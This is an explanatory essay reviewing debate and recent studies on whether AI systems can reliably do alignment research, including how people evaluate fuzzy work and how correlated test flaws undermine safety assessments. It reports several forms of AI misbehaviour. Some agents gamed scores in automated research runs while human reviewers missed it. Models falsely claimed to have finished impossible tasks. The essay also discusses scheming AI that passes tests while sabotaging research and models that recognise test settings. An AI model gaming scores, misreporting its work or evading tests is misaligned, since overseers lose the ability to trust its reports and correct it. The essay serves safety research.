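*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) took up Wentworth's scenario the following month, and Steven Byrnes objected to the scenario in the comments. Byrnes sees "AI that produces slop" as almost a synonym for "AI that doesn't work very well". If the AI's safety ideas only sound good, he argues, its ideas for improving itself should also only sound good, so it would not lead to superintelligence.

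Abram Demski answers that people can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement. If an AI suggests a hundred ways to make training faster and ninety don't work, developers discard the ninety and keep the rest. Long-term effects are much harder to test, so a change that works now but causes trouble later will pass the quick tests. The AI can also learn from these tests, which should make it better at predicting immediate effects than distant ones. Demski deliberately distinguishes short-term from long-term effects, rather than capability research from alignment research, because either kind of research can have both.

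Demski described watching a developer try out an AI tool that builds whole applications. The developer was amazed at first but grew steadily less impressed over a few hours, concluding that the tool worked best on the simple examples people try first. Demski expects the time before disappointment to grow from hours to months or years. He compares the abilities of such an AI to a plateau that ends in a cliff. People test it where testing is easy, find it excellent, and assume it will be just as good slightly beyond what they tested.

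Demski's answer resolves Byrnes's question about self-improvement, because an AI doesn't need to be good at everything to speed up work that can be tested quickly. Byrnes has a stronger point about what to do next. He thinks forming correct ideas about complicated, unfamiliar subjects is also the main ability AI still needs to become a dangerous superintelligence, so research that cures slop would bring the danger closer by the same amount. Demski agrees that such research would probably speed up AI in general. He compares it to giving a reckless teenager magic shoes that improve both speed and judgement. The teenager might reach a cliff sooner, but would be more likely to stop in time.

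### Can people get better at checking?

Carlsmith takes the evaluation problem seriously but thinks people can reduce it. He divides research by how people check it. For some research, they only have to see whether a number improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In "normal science", such as biology, they need more judgement, but they can keep correcting their mistakes with experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, they can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

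Some alignment research is conceptual, including much of the work on overall safety strategies. A lot of it is normal science, though, such as experiments on what makes a model cheat on tests. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using a large share of it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could:

- keep recent results in a specialised field, such as string theory, out of an AI's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them;
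- put subtle errors into philosophical arguments, and see which methods help people find errors that they had missed;
- train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to estimate how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

People also trust work because of where it came from. A reader who can't follow string theory can still rely on a textbook whose authors have good reputations and whose claims went through peer review. Carlsmith hopes that studies of how models behave, and tools for examining their inner workings, will give people similar grounds for trusting an AI.

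Clymer would also change the training. Graders would score an AI on how well it weighs evidence and identifies uncertainties, using questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. To test the result, developers could withhold post-2020 data from the AI and check whether it makes the key discoveries of the following years. Clymer acknowledges that the method fails if the AI is already seriously misaligned.

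These proposals make premise 3 less certain, because they give people a way to find out how good their checking is. They work best for errors that somebody already knows about. Researchers can't plant an error that the whole field shares, and Wentworth expects training to reward agreement among experts. A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a related problem. People can usually judge whether an idea matters once an AI points out that a paper is missing it, but they have no comparable way to confirm an AI's finding that nothing is missing.

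Carlsmith also qualifies his optimism. If biased evaluation spoils an experiment to make AI more capable, developers lose some time and try again, but they might not get another chance after a failed safety plan. A scheming AI could do well on every test and still sabotage the research that mattered. Good methods could also arrive too late if AI improves very quickly.

### Testing without building a superintelligence

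Carlsmith agrees with premise 4 when it is read literally. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a real chance to take over the world. But people often predict behaviour they have never observed. For example, Carlsmith can be confident that a friend won't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed that friend one. He also suggests that people might be able to confine a superintelligence and study only its inner workings, which would be less dangerous than using it.

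This is reassuring only to the extent that a superintelligence resembles the systems people have already tested, and Wentworth expects even modest changes to break current methods. One such method is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If stronger AI came from making this reasoning thousands of times longer, until it resembled the records of a whole simulated society, no one could read much of it. Some members of that society would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, and what they wrote might reveal little about what the system would do. Similarly, a charity's internal documents can be full of plans to reduce poverty while its work has quite different effects.

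This example undermines one form of evidence, but other forms might still be valid after the change. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring new problems, including a greater ability to interfere with tests, so the comparison to the friend with the knife understates the difficulty.

### Would companies accept the answer?

In some versions of Wentworth's story, the company fails for reasons other than misjudging the research. It never asks its alignment team for help, or wants only to appear safe, or acts in good faith but is so large and hard to steer that it adopts a simplified version of the team's plan, which doesn't work. A commenter on the post objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied that technical understanding makes good leadership easier. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, managers, regulators and average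 researchers can all use well-established knowledge without deceiving themselves, but alignment has little such knowledge so far.

AI could also make companies more careful. A commenter who returned to the post a year later thought it underweighted the possibility that AI stronger than early transformative AI, but short of superintelligence, would produce convincing evidence of the danger. Most people don't yet take that danger very seriously, so good evidence could change a lot. Another commenter expected arms-race pressure to outweigh fear.

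Byrnes questioned whether slop makes any difference at this point. In his view, people will build superintelligence whether AI gives them a convincing but wrong solution to alignment or admits that it doesn't know how to solve it. People can also be wrong about alignment without AI misleading them. Byrnes cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in Byrnes's opinion already believes, wrongly, that he has solved the problem.

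Demski called this a significant point. His own position depends partly on "I don't know" being a much safer answer than a convincing error, because it gives a company a reason to stop rather than continue. But it is safer only if the company would listen. Demski accepted that if the leading companies are confident enough to ignore a warning from their own AI, then sharing almost any research that makes their AI more capable, including research on reducing slop, is a bad idea.

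## Can people tell good AI-written alignment research from bad?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that people could check an AI's alignment research, believe it and be wrong. If the AI instead admitted it couldn't solve alignment, its developers would at least know they didn't have a solution. All four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and like Wentworth, they set scheming aside.

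They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps people study the next one. Each step ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely the next AI is not to be scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys that AI, which then helps assess its successor.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and sensible experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can usually tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it show one. Deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a much stronger one is both fuzzy and hard to check, because people's judgement on such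 questions is systematically flawed. Wentworth's third premise is about tasks like this, on which he expects AI's answers to look right but be wrong.

Alignment research has more of these tasks than research on making AI more capable. A developer who wants a model to score better on a mathematics test can train it and run the test. Alignment researchers can't safely test a powerful AI so directly. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the powerful AI.

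Scientists have made bad judgements of this sort before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists were able to correct that mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues share Carlsmith's worry that there might be no second chance after a failed safety plan. This worry applies mainly to the later steps of the chain, since mistakes about present-day models usually do much less harm and researchers have time to correct them.

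### Wrong results, and right results wrongly combined

An assessment can fail because a single piece of research is wrong, for instance when an agent concludes too much from one test. It can also fail when every piece is right within its stated uncertainty, if whoever combines them overlooks that they could all be mistaken for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all rely on one theory of how models behave, so if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

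An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is misaligned, and each of five tests has a 10% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now add a 5% chance of a flaw that all five share, such as a setting that the model recognises as a test, and suppose that this flaw makes every test miss. The chance that all five miss becomes

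0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05

or about one in 20. Five more tests with the same possible flaw would not reduce it noticeably. Looking at the tests one by one would give little warning either, because the chance that any single test misses rises only from 10% to 14.5%.

Suppose the developers initially put the chance that a model is misaligned at 20%, and a well-aligned model always passes the tests. If they treat the tests as independent, five passes reduce that chance to about one in 400,000. If they allow for the shared flaw, five passes reduce it only to about one in 81.

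Developers could ask an AI to pick a few key papers, so people have fewer results to combine. The assessment would then depend on that AI's judgement of which papers matter.

### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Human researchers also make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people might find AI's harder to catch.

As Wentworth also argued, training rewards what evaluators like, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name, and a reviewer might never think to check for that. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many blind spots, so their work is more likely to have the same flaws. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry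 and no one can trace how all the results behind an assessment are connected. Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. A company could reduce shared blind spots by using models from several developers, though those models would still have learned from much of the same text. More research could help if some of it repeats earlier work using different methods. The point about training is the hardest to answer, because more feedback from the same reviewers would make the problem worse.

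Developers would therefore need to train AI to do fuzzy tasks well without relying on people's approval of the finished work. They could train it on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it will have learned the wrong thing. Developers could also divide a hard question into parts that people can check. Some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is, would still require judgement, and somebody would have to combine the answers while allowing for the flaws they share.

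### Research that a test can score

The AI company Anthropic has tested AI on the crisper side of alignment research. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, get a score and try again. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

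share achieved = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have achieved half. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, so it was zero if the model failed to improve on even one. An agent therefore could not succeed by working on only the easiest test.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, they also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another.

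Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the top score will be about 8 points too high on average. The evidence that the AI's methods work, which comes from the unseen tests, is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI beats people.

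The study also shows how a group of results can suggest a problem that no single result does. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Every winning method passed, but the model's score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error. If the ten cases were independent and rises were as likely as falls, ten falls would happen about once in 1,000 times. The cases aren't fully independent, because they involve only five models and one set of 200 questions, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

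A smaller experiment was closer to the plan of having each AI align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet was trying to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

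*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that AI can also design experiments well when the results are measurable. Models planned experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). These were general AI research tasks, and somebody had already chosen the problems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to measure with any metric.

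Neither study tests Wentworth's third premise, because both used scores to measure success. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly because the results could be scored. Both studies do show that AI can do a useful part of alignment research without producing slop. They provide no evidence on Wentworth's fifth premise, that companies will accept a wrong answer, because nobody had to decide whether to trust a result that no test could confirm.

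### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to work on is a fuzzy task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated the two at least two points apart.

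Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The scores are therefore too imprecise to rank the models, and even Fable 5's is hard to distinguish from guessing. The human figure is also uncertain. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. The 92 pairs also come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

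The models' low scores may partly reflect a habit, perhaps an easy one to fix, rather than a general inability to judge research. The researchers had written or selected a question to prompt each proposal, and the models tended to prefer the proposal that better answered its question, even though they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If this figure and the 60% come from the same set-up, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

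The researchers' disagreements with each other are more relevant to whether people can judge such work. Before discussion, they agreed on 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. Even when one researcher had rated two proposals at least two points apart, agreement before discussion was only 46–59%, depending on that researcher's confidence, so similarity between proposals doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Discussion helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards. Agreement then rose to 68%, or about 80% when the ratings were also at least two points apart.

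One reader objected that the judges had too little time. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. More time might well have helped the models too, since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Another reader pointed out that the judges could discuss their choices and the models could not. The fair comparison is between models and people after discussion, because people working alone did little better than chance.

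TASTE supports the part of premise 3 about people's judgement, at least for quick decisions about proposals. It can't show whether AI's finished research is wrong. The answers it counts as correct are only the preferences of confident researchers, so a model would be rewarded for sharing a mistake common in the field. The implications for premise 5 are unclear, because when experts disagree this much, a company could probably find someone to approve a bad plan but would probably also hear from someone who objected.

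### Automated runs and work graded by hand

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has described three automated research projects. In each, a group of four to six Claude agents submitted up to a couple of hundred pieces of work, typically over about 16 hours. The agents' language became harder to understand as the work went on, and people who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. In one case, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused. The researcher had missed that some were gaming the score, as a few agents also did in Anthropic's study. In another case, a researcher dismissed an entire run that contained stretches of real work.

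In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually produced a correct and useful result, so AI doesn't always produce slop when it has no useful score to pursue.

Three cases can't show how often people misjudge such work. The team found some of the problems the researchers had missed by asking agents about their goals and having another AI assess the answers, and this method also makes mistakes. These cases still come closest to testing premise 5, because a knowledgeable person accepted an account that made a run look better than it was. But little depended on that judgement, and the gaming did not spoil the overall result. The team also found the gaming when it looked again, which a company racing to deploy its next model might not do.

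AI models also sometimes overstate their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite an account by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher, of models overselling incomplete work. They also report that in 29% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Anyone who knows that a task is impossible can spot this immediately. A model's claim to have settled whether a safety technique will work on superintelligence would be much harder to refute.

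Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checks models' work by hand. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged the results by the standards expected of human work, and the two leading models averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

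Epoch's graders spotted the flaws in work that a benchmark might have overrated, which counts against a sweeping version of premise 3. But they do these tasks themselves and know what a good result looks like. An alignment team judging a plan for superintelligence would have no such experience, and graders can only record the faults they notice. The models' preference for their own work is also a problem for companies that want AI to review AI-written work, because the reviewer may miss the same faults as the model that wrote it.

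Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of premise 3. Carlsmith's idea was to plant errors in single arguments, and they extend it to a whole collection of research papers. One team would have an AI hide the errors, and another team would try to find them using AI.
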